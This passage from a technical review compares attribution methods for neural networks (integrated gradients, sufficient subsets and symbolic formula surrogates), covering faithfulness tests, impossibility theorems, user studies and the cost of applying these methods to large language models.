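SLIME had a negative R² at three of the five California Housing inputs and one of the five Concrete inputs. One of these formulas, −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅ (variables are numbered from zero), is easy to read but predicts the network's output less accurately than a constant would. SLIME's weighting may contribute to such failures. If σ² is the neighbours' variance in a single input, a typical generated point has a weight of about e⁻⁴, or 0.02, with eight inputs, and practically zero with the 108 inputs of Adult. The fit would then depend mostly on the real neighbours, but the test used generated points.

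The comparison did not include IG. These error measures do not apply to it directly, because IG does not predict the network's output at neighbouring inputs.

### Imitation and interpretation

A formula can reproduce a network's outputs without explaining the network. One reason is that the two can agree on the sampled points but differ elsewhere, as with the label-fitted formula in Wetzel's correlated-features experiment. Testing the formula on new points helps, but only for the kinds of input tested. SLIME's test points all came from the neighbourhood used for fitting, so they could not reveal an error like the cosine boundary in the spiral example.

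A formula can closely match a network's outputs and still have very different derivatives. Suppose a network computes x and the formula is x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The two never differ by more than 0.01, but the formula's slope varies between −9 and 11 while the network's is always 1. Importance scores based on the formula's slope would be unreliable. Comparing the derivatives at points not used in fitting would reveal the error, and for a network with one output this takes only one backward pass per point.

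*Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), describes an earlier method with two versions, one that fits trees to a model's outputs and one that fits them to its derivatives. SymTorch's tests of SLIME do not compare derivatives.

The other reason is that different internal steps can produce the same output. One network might compute (x₁ + x₂)² by adding and then squaring, while another computes x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² term by term. A formula for the final output cannot distinguish the two networks, but formulas for their components might. SymTorch therefore records the inputs and outputs of a chosen component while the network runs on sample data. It uses PySR to fit a formula to each of the component's outputs, and the user can replace the component with formulas from the Pareto front.

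Tan and colleagues tried this on networks that predict the motion of particles. One component computes a message for each pair of particles, and another adds up the messages and outputs an acceleration. The search found the correct form of the force law in four of eight attempts when each message had 100 numbers, and in all eight when each had two, the number of dimensions in the simulation. A component is more likely to have a short formula if the network's design prevents it from spreading one quantity over many numbers.

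For two of the force laws, the recovered formulas did not contain the mass of the particle receiving the force. The component had probably learned accelerations, which are forces divided by that mass, instead of forces. The network's final output would be the same in either case, so a formula fitted to that output could not have shown which one the component had learned.

Replacing a component with its formula tests whether the rest of the network still works. Tan and colleagues did this with a network trained on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. On a later part of the training trajectory, the replacement raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7, which is still small compared with the data's variance of 8,631. Retraining the surrounding layers reduced the error to 12.7.

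On 200 new trajectories, however, the versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original network, which means the formulas did not behave like the component they replaced. Tan and colleagues suggest that the original had learned piecewise rules that did not generalise. A faithful formula would have reproduced the resulting errors, so a replacement test of faithfulness has to compare the two versions' outputs on each input, before any retraining.

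## Faithfulness and interpretability: the methods compared on one function

No published experiment appears to run integrated gradients, a sufficient-subset method and gradient matching on the same network. A function small enough to calculate by hand can still show how their results differ. The example below and its calculations do not come from the papers cited here.

### One formula inside two networks

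Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂². One network computes g and another computes h = g + g³. At the input (1, 1), g is 2, so the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 2 + 2³ = 10. At the baseline (0, 0), both output 0.

The line from the baseline to the input runs through the points (t, t). The partial derivatives of g there are 1 and 2t, and each averages 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. Both inputs rise by 1, so IG for g is (1, 1).

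For h, the chain rule multiplies both derivatives by 1 + 3g². On the line, g is t + t², so this factor is 1 + 3t² + 6t³ + 3t⁴. The attributions are

IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 + 3t² + 6t³ + 3t⁴) dt = 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 4.1

IG₂ = ∫₀¹ 2t(1 + 3t² + 6t³ + 3t⁴) dt = 1 + 1.5 + 2.4 + 1 = 5.9

The two inputs get equal shares of the total for g, but x₂ gets 59% for h. The factor is largest near the end of the line, where the derivative with respect to x₂ is also largest.

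| | Network computing g | Network computing g + g³ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 2 | 10 |
| IG | (1, 1) | (4.1, 5.9) |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (13, 26) |
| Gradient divided by its length | (0.447, 0.894) | (0.447, 0.894) |
| Target of gradient matching | x₁ + x₂² | x₁ + x₂² |

The target formula for gradient matching is the same for both networks, because the factor 1 + 3g² is always positive, so it never changes the gradient's direction. In practice, a search might not find this formula, though Wetzel's search did recover a similar formula, x₁² + 2x₂², from a classifier.

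The IG scores changed because IG divides up the output's value, which rose from 2 to 10. The formula stayed the same because it describes the concept, meaning the quantity on which the output depends, and that did not change. Someone who wants to know how an estimate of 10 came about needs the IG scores, since x₁ + x₂² alone does not show that the estimate is 10. But finding the rule requires the formula, because IG gives x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂² the same scores, (1, 1).

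### One decision and two sufficient sets

Now suppose the decision is positive when g exceeds 0.5. For the network that computes h, the matching threshold is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The two networks then make the same decision for every input, so they have the same sufficient subsets.

| Inputs kept at 1 | Others set to zero | Others free between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | g = 1, positive | g = 1 + x₂², which is at least 1, so always positive |
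| x₂ | g = 1, positive | g = x₁ + 1, which can fall to 0, so not always positive |
| none | g = 0, not positive | g can fall to −1, so not always positive |

With zero-masking, either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough. If the free input may take any value between −1 and 1, only x₁ is enough. This is because x₂² is never negative, so x₂ cannot bring g below 1 while x₁ is 1.

By this stricter standard, x₁ is the input that matters, but the gradient gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and IG for h also ranks x₂ first. These results are all correct. They differ because the gradient describes small changes at (1, 1), IG describes the change from (0, 0), and the subset accounts for the worst case over a whole range.

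### Seven tests of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for tests that check quite different properties.

*Completeness* checks whether attributions add up to the change in output. IG passes for both networks, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 4.1 + 5.9 = 10. But attributions of (10, 0) would also pass for h, so the test can expose a numerical error without showing that the change is divided sensibly between the inputs.

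*Deletion* starts from the input and replaces features in decreasing order of attribution, and the output should fall quickly. *Insertion* starts from a baseline and restores features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. The usual score is the area under the curve. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, these tests need no human annotation, but both depend on the value that stands in for a missing feature. For the network that computes g, three replacement values give three answers:

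| Replacement value | Output without x₁ | Output without x₂ | Input that appears more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | x₂ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | x₁ |

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods on real networks also depends on the replacement value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes the result depend less on any single replacement, but it still depends on which ones are included. In the example, the average over all three replacement values favours x₁, while the average over 0.5 and 0 favours x₂.

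A method can also be built to do well on the test, and those in *Learn to Rank* and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimise deletion and insertion directly. Both papers therefore report other measures. *Learn to Rank* tracks classification accuracy as the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring regions are removed, and says its extra tests show that the gains are not artefacts of the training objective. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* adds tests of robustness to noise and sensitivity to randomised weights, but on only 100 of its 1,000 images because the tests take so much computation.

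Whether a higher or lower score is better depends on the measure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class flips, so a larger deletion area is better. With the more usual measure, the predicted probability, a smaller area is better. The paper uses flips to make the evaluation more robust. According to the paper, a method called Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable if the test used the change in predicted probability, because it directly measures how zeroing features affects the prediction.

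*Retraining after removal* is meant to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers remove the highest-scoring features from the data, train a new network and measure how much accuracy it loses. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) note in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the new network may use parts of the input that the original ignored. Wetzel's experiment with correlated products shows how this could mislead. The original network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but either product alone separates the classes. If researchers removed x₁ and x₂, a new network could classify just as well using x₃x₄, and the test would wrongly suggest that the original had not used x₁ and x₂.

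*Parameter randomisation* replaces trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Srinivas and Fleuret propose a stricter requirement, that an explanation respond to any change in the function. Gradient matching is designed to violate this requirement, since it is meant to find the same formula for g and g + g³. IG responds to that change but still violates the requirement, because adding a constant to the output changes the function but not the attributions.

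*Sufficiency* applies most directly to subsets, as in the previous example. A user can also apply it to scores by keeping only the highest-ranked inputs. For h, this means keeping x₂, which passes with zero-masking but fails when x₁ may drop to −1.

*Held-out fidelity* measures how well a surrogate predicts the network's output at new points. Near (1, 1), the best linear approximation to g is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and its error is (x₂ − 1)². The error is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of the input but can reach 1 at a distance of 1. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without the region it applies to, which Poyiadzi and colleagues call coverage. They treat fidelity, complexity and coverage as three competing aims and suggest fitting surrogates over a range of regions instead of looking for a single correct region. They also refitted each surrogate 500 times on fresh samples, which shows how much the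 coefficients vary because of sampling noise.

The formula x₁ + x₂² would fail a fidelity test on the network that computes h, because it gives 2 where the network gives 10. It passes once a second fit supplies the outer function t + t³.

*Gradient agreement* compares directions instead of values, and the same formula passes this test for both networks without the second fit. The test can still miss an error, as in the earlier example of a function that equals x₁² for positive x₁ and 2x₁² for negative x₁. Held-out fidelity would expose that error.

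### Why one number cannot rank all three

The next table sorts the tests by the kind of explanation they can judge. It follows from the definitions and not from an experiment.

| Test | Scores for each input | Sufficient subsets | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | no | no |
| Deletion and insertion | yes | one cut-off only | after deriving scores |
| Retraining after removal | yes | yes | only for which inputs appear |
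| Parameter randomisation | yes | yes | yes |
| Sufficiency | after choosing a cut-off | yes | after adding a threshold |
| Held-out fidelity | no, unless the scores define a surrogate | only for the claim that the class stays the same | yes |
| Gradient agreement | only for scores meant as gradients | no | yes |

Only parameter randomisation applies to all three kinds of explanation without a conversion. It detects failures but does not measure how good an explanation is, and it needs a different measure of change for each kind, such as the correlation between two heatmaps, the overlap between two subsets or the distance between two formulas.

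Researchers could rank the methods if they converted every explanation to the same form, but much of the result would depend on the conversion. Turning a formula into a ranking of inputs would lose how the inputs combine, while turning IG scores into a subset would make the result depend on a cut-off that IG does not provide. Gradient agreement also gives odd results for IG. The angle between IG and the gradient is 18 degrees for g and 8 degrees for h, although IG is equally exact for both.

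Some requirements for an explanation also conflict on the networks g and h. A measure that gives higher scores to explanations that change whenever the output changes would favour IG, while one that gives higher scores to explanations that stay the same while the concept does would favour the formula. Users therefore need to decide whether an explanation should follow the output or the concept before they choose a measure.

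### Limits that no attribution method can avoid

Some of the conflicts between these tests are mathematical. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can, in general, satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear in each. Weak dependence requires the explanation to stay the same throughout a region. The gradient meets this requirement but generally fails completeness, because inputs with the same gradient can have different outputs.

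In the two-neuron network from the first section, both neurons are active at (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the network computes x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 at both points. From a zero baseline, IG is (−0.5, 2.5) at (1, 1) and (0.5, 6.5) at (2, 2). The score for x₁ changes sign even though its coefficient is 1 at both points, because IG averages gradients along the path from the baseline, and a smaller share of the path to (2, 2) lies in the region before both neurons are active.

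Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient representation avoids the conflict by scoring the constant terms inside the network as well as the inputs. For the two-neuron network at (1, 1), the gradient multiplied by the input gives 1 + 4 = 5, and the constant inside the first neuron contributes 3 × (−1) = −3. The total is 2, which equals the logit.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether users can answer practical questions about a network's behaviour near an input from attributions. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of approval. An auditor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues treat each question as a test in which the user must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls",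 using only the attribution.

They prove that, for any method that is complete and linear,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, taken over all networks that fit it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user correctly rejects the first hypothesis, taken over all networks that fit the second. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The result covers IG and SHAP, and it assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the networks can represent simple piecewise linear functions. Linearity here means only that, if a function is a sum of separate terms for each feature, a feature's score is determined by its own term.

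Functions of one variable are enough to see why the theorem holds. Take the baseline 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with a function g that equals 3x up to 0.5 and 2 − x afterwards. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in each case. Near the input, however, f rises and g falls. A third function could equal f near the input but start from −4 at the baseline, which would give x a score of 5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a network can combine any score with any behaviour near the input.

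This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid the bad cases. To show that errors are common even for simple functions, Bilodeau and colleagues consider axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that complete and linear methods get the sign of the slope at x = 1 wrong for 25% to 50% of these functions. As printed, the result needs another condition on the baseline, such as a mean of zero. For n = 2, a single baseline at 0.8 gives an error rate of only about 2%. With the usual baseline of 0, IG is a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 1, which happens 15% of the time.

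Other theorems concern narrower failures. As Bilodeau and colleagues recount, Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the right advice switches abruptly. In a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that if retraining produces equally good networks that rank two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each network cannot stay the same across them. They call a method "complete" if it ranks every feature, which is unrelated to IG's completeness. They also wrongly state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although IG has both. Their basic argument is sound, but it limits claims about the data more than explanations of one fixed network. A formula taken from a retrained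 network could change for the same reason.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover symbolic formulas or sufficient subsets of inputs. If f = φ(g) and φ is increasing, the derivatives of g have the same signs as those of f, so an accurate gradient-matched formula shows which way to move each input to increase f. If a subset is proved sufficient over a radius, changing the other inputs within that radius cannot change the class. These advantages follow from the definitions, but they hold only if the search for a formula or the proof succeeds. Nobody appears to have measured them against IG on the same tasks.

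### Integrated gradients on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They determined the correct answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording the output.

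IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. IG generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum rather than to zero, but it often remained near chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks and failed on others. Every method was close to guessing on images.

This is the most direct evidence against reading IG as advice about what to change. It is weaker evidence about IG's own aim, which is to account for the difference from a baseline. The questions were local, which favours the gradient. The image tests also covered only single pixels, ten per example, and one pixel seldom has much effect on an image classifier, so they don't show whether a heatmap can identify an important region. Some researchers do misread attributions as showing what a change would do, though. Bilodeau and colleagues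 cite a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

IG has done better on tests of regions, though not consistently. It beat the plain gradient when Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out pixels in 2016, and the comparison with SplitCAM gave mixed results. On the LSC score, IG did much worse than SMUG, but a search that didn't use the network's internal workings did better than either.

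Bilodeau and colleagues recommend using a method that answers the question directly when one is available. To test whether a watermark matters, one can change it many times and run the network on each version. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, for ten pixels and a network whose output changes smoothly.

### Controls against false findings

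In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because several of its methods, including some saliency maps, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

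The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with a control. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and records how well each explanation fits. If T is the fit for the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with a fit of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For attributions, the paper suggests measuring fit by the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs.

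Its experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. On film reviews, probes detected positive or negative sentiment in every layer of BERT, a language model, far more accurately than guessing would. But in no layer were they significantly more accurate than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech were significantly more accurate than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The comparison does not show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already present in the representations of individual words.

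A control of this kind would be useful for formulas, because a symbolic search tries a very large number of candidates and keeps the best. Neither gradient-matching study compared its losses with those from randomised networks. However, an untrained network with smooth activations may be almost linear over the range of the data, so a short linear formula could match its gradients well. That formula would describe the random network correctly, but it would be false to claim that the network had learned it from training.

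Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and randomised controls do not solve it. The paper calls a task identifiable if only one explanation fits best, and recommends reporting all of them when several do. The small example has this problem with zero-masking, where {x₁} and {x₂} are both smallest sufficient sets. Reporting only one would suggest that the other input could be left out but the reported one could not. Widening the allowed changes to the range from −1 to 1 makes the test stricter and leaves {x₁} as the only smallest sufficient set.

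### Sparsity, length and human performance

Like faithfulness, interpretability is measured in different units for different methods. Sparsity counts the inputs in an explanation, which is one for the subset {x₁} and two for IG. Formula length counts nodes, and x₁ + x₂² has five when the square is written as a multiplication. The subset is arguably the simplest of the three explanations, but it also leaves out the most, and neither count measures what a reader understands.

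Even among formulas, length is an imperfect guide to readability. Both x₁ + x₂ and sin(exp(x₁)) have three nodes, but most people would find the sum easier to work with. Wetzel lists three things that make a formula readable: familiar operations, low complexity and context. Physicists can write the central equation of the Standard Model compactly enough to print on a mug, but only a reader who knows quantum field theory can use it. Wetzel's search can limit a formula's operations and length, but it cannot give readers the context they need.

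User studies provide a different kind of evidence by measuring what people can do with an explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications, all on image classification or related tasks. The maps helped in some studies but not in others, and sometimes they made performance worse. According to the review, automated measures cannot replace user studies because the two typically disagree. A high deletion score is therefore little evidence that a map will help people.

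*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict how an image network will classify new pictures. Participants who saw maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation did better than those without them, but still predicted correctly only 60.7% of the time. The study concludes that maps of individual images are not enough for a solid understanding of a network, partly because they can only show features that occupy a particular place in the image. It recommends combining them with global explanations.

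User studies have also tested formulas, but with different questions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey in which people calculated a formula's value or described how the result changes when one part varies. For example, x₁ + x₂² at (0.5, −1) is 1.5, and as x₂ goes from −1 to 1, the result falls and then rises again. The study built a model of readability from the answers and people's confidence in them. Besides length, the model could use the number of operations in a formula, how many of them are not basic arithmetic, and how many of those are nested, as in sin(exp(x₁)). The survey had few respondents, and their expertise was unevenly distributed.

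*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) instead learns what an individual user finds readable. During the search for formulas, the user gives feedback on those whose estimated readability is most uncertain, and the program uses this feedback to guide the search.

Neither formula study concerns formulas extracted from a trained network to explain it. A person can calculate x₁ + x₂² perfectly and still predict the network badly if the formula is inaccurate or the person does not know the threshold. No study appears to have given people a gradient-matched formula, a sufficient subset or an IG heatmap for the same network and compared how well they predict its outputs. Such a study could rank the three kinds of explanation, but only for that task and those readers.

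## Cost and use on large models

These methods are easy to apply by hand to a function of two inputs, but they differ sharply in how much computation they need on language models, which have billions of weights and may process thousands of words at once. Researchers already run IG on models with 8 billion parameters. They have used formulas to describe only single layers or simple tasks, and proofs about whole language models are not yet feasible.

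### Where the computing time goes

IG needs one gradient per step, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. At 50 steps, explaining the next token (a word or part of a word) after a prompt takes 50 backward passes. A longer prompt makes each pass slower but does not add passes. Explaining 200 output tokens separately takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 backward passes. The steps are independent, so a program can run several at once.

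Explaining the whole answer at once takes far fewer passes. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and IG is linear, so 50 passes on the sum give the same scores as adding up the 200 separate explanations, provided they all use the same path. However, the single run does not show which part of the prompt led to which word. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compromise by explaining one sentence at a time, which takes 500 passes for a ten-sentence answer at 50 steps per sentence.

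Proofs like those of Bassan and colleagues take more computation because they need one verifier query per input, and the time for each query can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The largest network in the verification studies had about 230,000 ReLUs. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, has about 251,000 feed-forward hidden units per token (28 layers of 8,960), so a 1,000-token prompt involves about 251 million, not counting the attention layers. SMUG avoids most of this growth by constraining only first-layer neurons, but it loses the guarantee about the output.

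The computation a formula search needs depends mainly on the number of variables. If a formula has five places for a variable, 16 variables, the largest number in the gradient-matching tests, can fill them in 16⁵ ways, or about a million. With 32 variables there are about 34 million ways, and with 1,536, the number of values that represent one token in Qwen2.5-1.5B, there are about 8.5 × 10¹⁵. The choice of operations multiplies these figures. PySR does not try every combination, but having more of them makes a good formula harder to find.

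Splitting the problem makes the search much smaller. Tan and colleagues point out that if a function consists of one formula inside another, with N candidates for each, a joint search must consider N² combinations, while separate searches consider 2N candidates in total. With a million candidates for each formula, that is a trillion combinations compared with two million candidates.

Gradient matching adds one backward pass per data point. For the 10,000 points in Wetzel's experiments, this takes as much computation as the 200-token explanation above. But the gradients need to be computed only once, and the resulting formula is meant to hold for every input. The search that follows takes more computation because it has to differentiate every candidate formula.

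### Why tokens cause trouble

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually, so IG instead moves each token's embedding gradually from a baseline to its actual value. The points in between do not correspond to any word and did not occur in training. Completeness still fixes the total of the scores, but how IG divides that total among tokens depends on the model's behaviour at those points.

Text also has no baseline as obvious as a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros, while Walker and Ewetz use the embedding of the end-of-text token. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) typically uses the padding token, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses the average of all tokens in the model's reasoning. Results from these studies are hard to compare because the baseline can change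 the scores completely.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this problem in its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changed inputs must be of a kind used in training. Embeddings halfway to zero fail the second condition in an ordinary language model. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, have a more natural baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the prompt, keeps the text generated so far, and uses the resulting activations as the IG baseline. This baseline comes from a kind of input used in training, although the points on the path may still be unlike anything the model produced in training.

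IG scores every coordinate of a token's embedding, so users must combine these scores into one per token. Adding them preserves completeness, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If a token had two coordinates with scores of 0.6 and −0.5, its total would be 0.1. Taking the Euclidean length of the scores instead would give 0.78, making the token look far more important.

The difficulty with sufficient subsets is deciding which values the other tokens may take. With a vocabulary of 50,000, three free tokens allow 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A verifier could instead let each free token's embedding vary within a small radius, but if no other word's embedding lies within that radius, the proof covers only the original text. The CIFAR-10 proofs have the same weakness.

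Symbolic formulas lose more of their usefulness on large models than other explanations do. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives Qwen2.5-1.5B about 1.5 million input coordinates, and a single coordinate has no agreed meaning. Readers could not interpret a formula containing the 412th coordinate of the 30th token, even if it were short and exact.

### How well IG does on language models

The published scores are mixed. Walker and Ewetz ran IG with 20 steps on four models and compared it with a simpler method. That method replaces one sentence of the prompt at a time with end-of-text tokens and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. The table gives their results for multi-step arithmetic questions with irrelevant sentences added. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the answer's probability as sentences are removed, most important first, so lower is better. Coverage is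 the percentage of relevant sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share, and higher is better.

| Model | Deletion: IG | Deletion: sentence replacement | Coverage: IG | Coverage: sentence replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.257 | 0.289 | 0.551 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.160 | 0.262 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 | 0.238 | 0.382 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.195 | 0.582 | 0.230 |

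Integrated gradients (IG) did worse than sentence replacement on deletion for three of the four models, but did better on coverage for three of the four. The deletion test favours sentence replacement because the test and the method both replace sentences with the same end-of-text tokens. IG's poor results on Llama 3 8B are harder to dismiss because it did worse on both measures.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares IG with random scores. Its test masks tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift. Methods that give higher scores on average would otherwise keep more tokens, so the test first raises each method's scores to a power that makes the expected share of kept tokens the same for every method. IG ran with 16 steps on Llama-3.1-8B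 and Mistral-7B.

When the test kept the high-scoring tokens, IG did better than random scores on both models, with averages of 0.504 against 0.427 on one and 0.458 against 0.365 on the other. When the test removed those tokens, IG did better on one model, with 0.864 against 0.779, and tied with random scores at 0.499 on the other. The averages also obscure a weakness of IG and the other methods, which mostly did better than random scores only at settings above one half, where the test keeps or removes a large part of the text.

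Whether IG is worth its extra passes depends on the task. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used attributions to pick out the essential steps in a chain of reasoning. Five-step IG found marginally shorter sets of reasoning steps than the plain gradient, but the study kept the gradient because IG required substantially more computation. *GrAInS* (2025), which selects influential tokens to steer a model's behaviour, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

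Some newer methods need a single backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a small change to each token's embedding could move the model's final hidden state in a chosen direction. Two of its three variants beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The scores are lengths, so they have no sign and do not add up to the output as IG scores do.

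All of these scores can miss influence that passes through intermediate text that the model writes. Suppose 20% of the influence on an answer comes from the first sentence of the prompt and 80% comes from an intermediate sentence, which depends entirely on the second sentence of the prompt. An explanation limited to direct influence credits only the first sentence of the prompt. Walker and Ewetz trace the influence back through the intermediate text, which gives 20% to the first sentence and 80% to the second. This improved IG's deletion score in every test they report, for example from 0.474 to 0.412 for Llama 3 8B on questions about long passages. The method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest, so its scores no longer have IG's completeness.

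### Using IG to find the parts that matter

Researchers also use IG to find circuits, which are small sets of internal components that carry out a task. A common task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The direct way to test a component is activation patching, which runs the model on the sentence, replaces the component's output with the one from a sentence with different names, and checks whether the answer changes. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes, this takes a forward pass for every component and every example. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, so testing the heads alone on 100 examples takes 14,400 passes.

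Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced by Hanna and colleagues in 2024, estimates all these effects together. Its score for a component is

(a_altered − a_original) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L at step k

where a is the component's activation and L measures the model's success on the task. If an activation rises from 2 to 5 when the names change, and the average gradient of the correct answer's log-probability is −0.4, the estimated effect of the replacement is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses five steps, which for 100 examples means about 500 backward passes.

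The formula has the same form as IG but uses an altered sentence as the baseline, so both ends of the path are real text. This removes one of the problems with zero or padding embeddings. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* describes the path as running between the two sets of activations, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as running between the two inputs. In a nonlinear model, the two versions can give different scores.

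EAP-IG is now a standard first step in other work. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to choose which parts of a model to edit when changing a fact, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to locate components that make a model overstate its confidence. Both use it instead of the plain gradient because of saturation.

The results still depend on a baseline. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, argue that different altered sentences for the same task can produce different circuits. Instead of using altered sentences, they compute gradients with respect to the weights on several paraphrases and look for directions that the gradients have in common. They report results comparable to or better than those of EAP-IG and related methods on 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which both have fewer than 200 million parameters.

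EAP-IG gives a ranked list of components. It does not show what any of them computes, which is where a formula could help.

### Formulas in place of layers

Tan and colleagues put formulas inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its 28 layers has a feed-forward network, or MLP, which turns 1,536 numbers into 8,960 and back into 1,536. That is too many variables for a formula search, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They then used PySR to fit eight formulas per layer to 6,000 recorded examples.

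They measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The unmodified model scored 10.79. The next table shows how far perplexity rose as they replaced more layers, starting with the layers whose replacement did the least harm. In the "PCA only" test, the original MLP still ran, but its inputs and outputs were compressed.

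| Layers changed | Formulas | PCA only | MLP removed | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 3 | +1.65 | +1.65 | +2.25 | 7.4% | 473 MB (8.0%) |
| 4 | +2.55 | +2.96 | +3.82 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | +6.38 | +10.06 | +9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | +19.72 | +58.73 | +40.82 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

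Replacing the MLP in one layer with formulas raised perplexity to 11.24, and doing so in four layers raised it to 13.34. The single layer mattered little, since removing its MLP added only 0.57 to perplexity. Using the formulas instead avoided about a fifth of that increase. Removing the MLP gave the same 2.4% speedup as replacing it.

The paper makes two conflicting claims about PCA. The first is that formulas do less damage than PCA alone at every number of layers. The second is that the two do nearly the same damage at most of them, so compression is the main source of the damage and the formulas add almost none. The table supports the first claim, though the margin at three layers is only 0.002. The second holds for one to three layers, but PCA alone does 16% more damage than the formulas at four layers, 58% more at seven, and about three times as much at ten.

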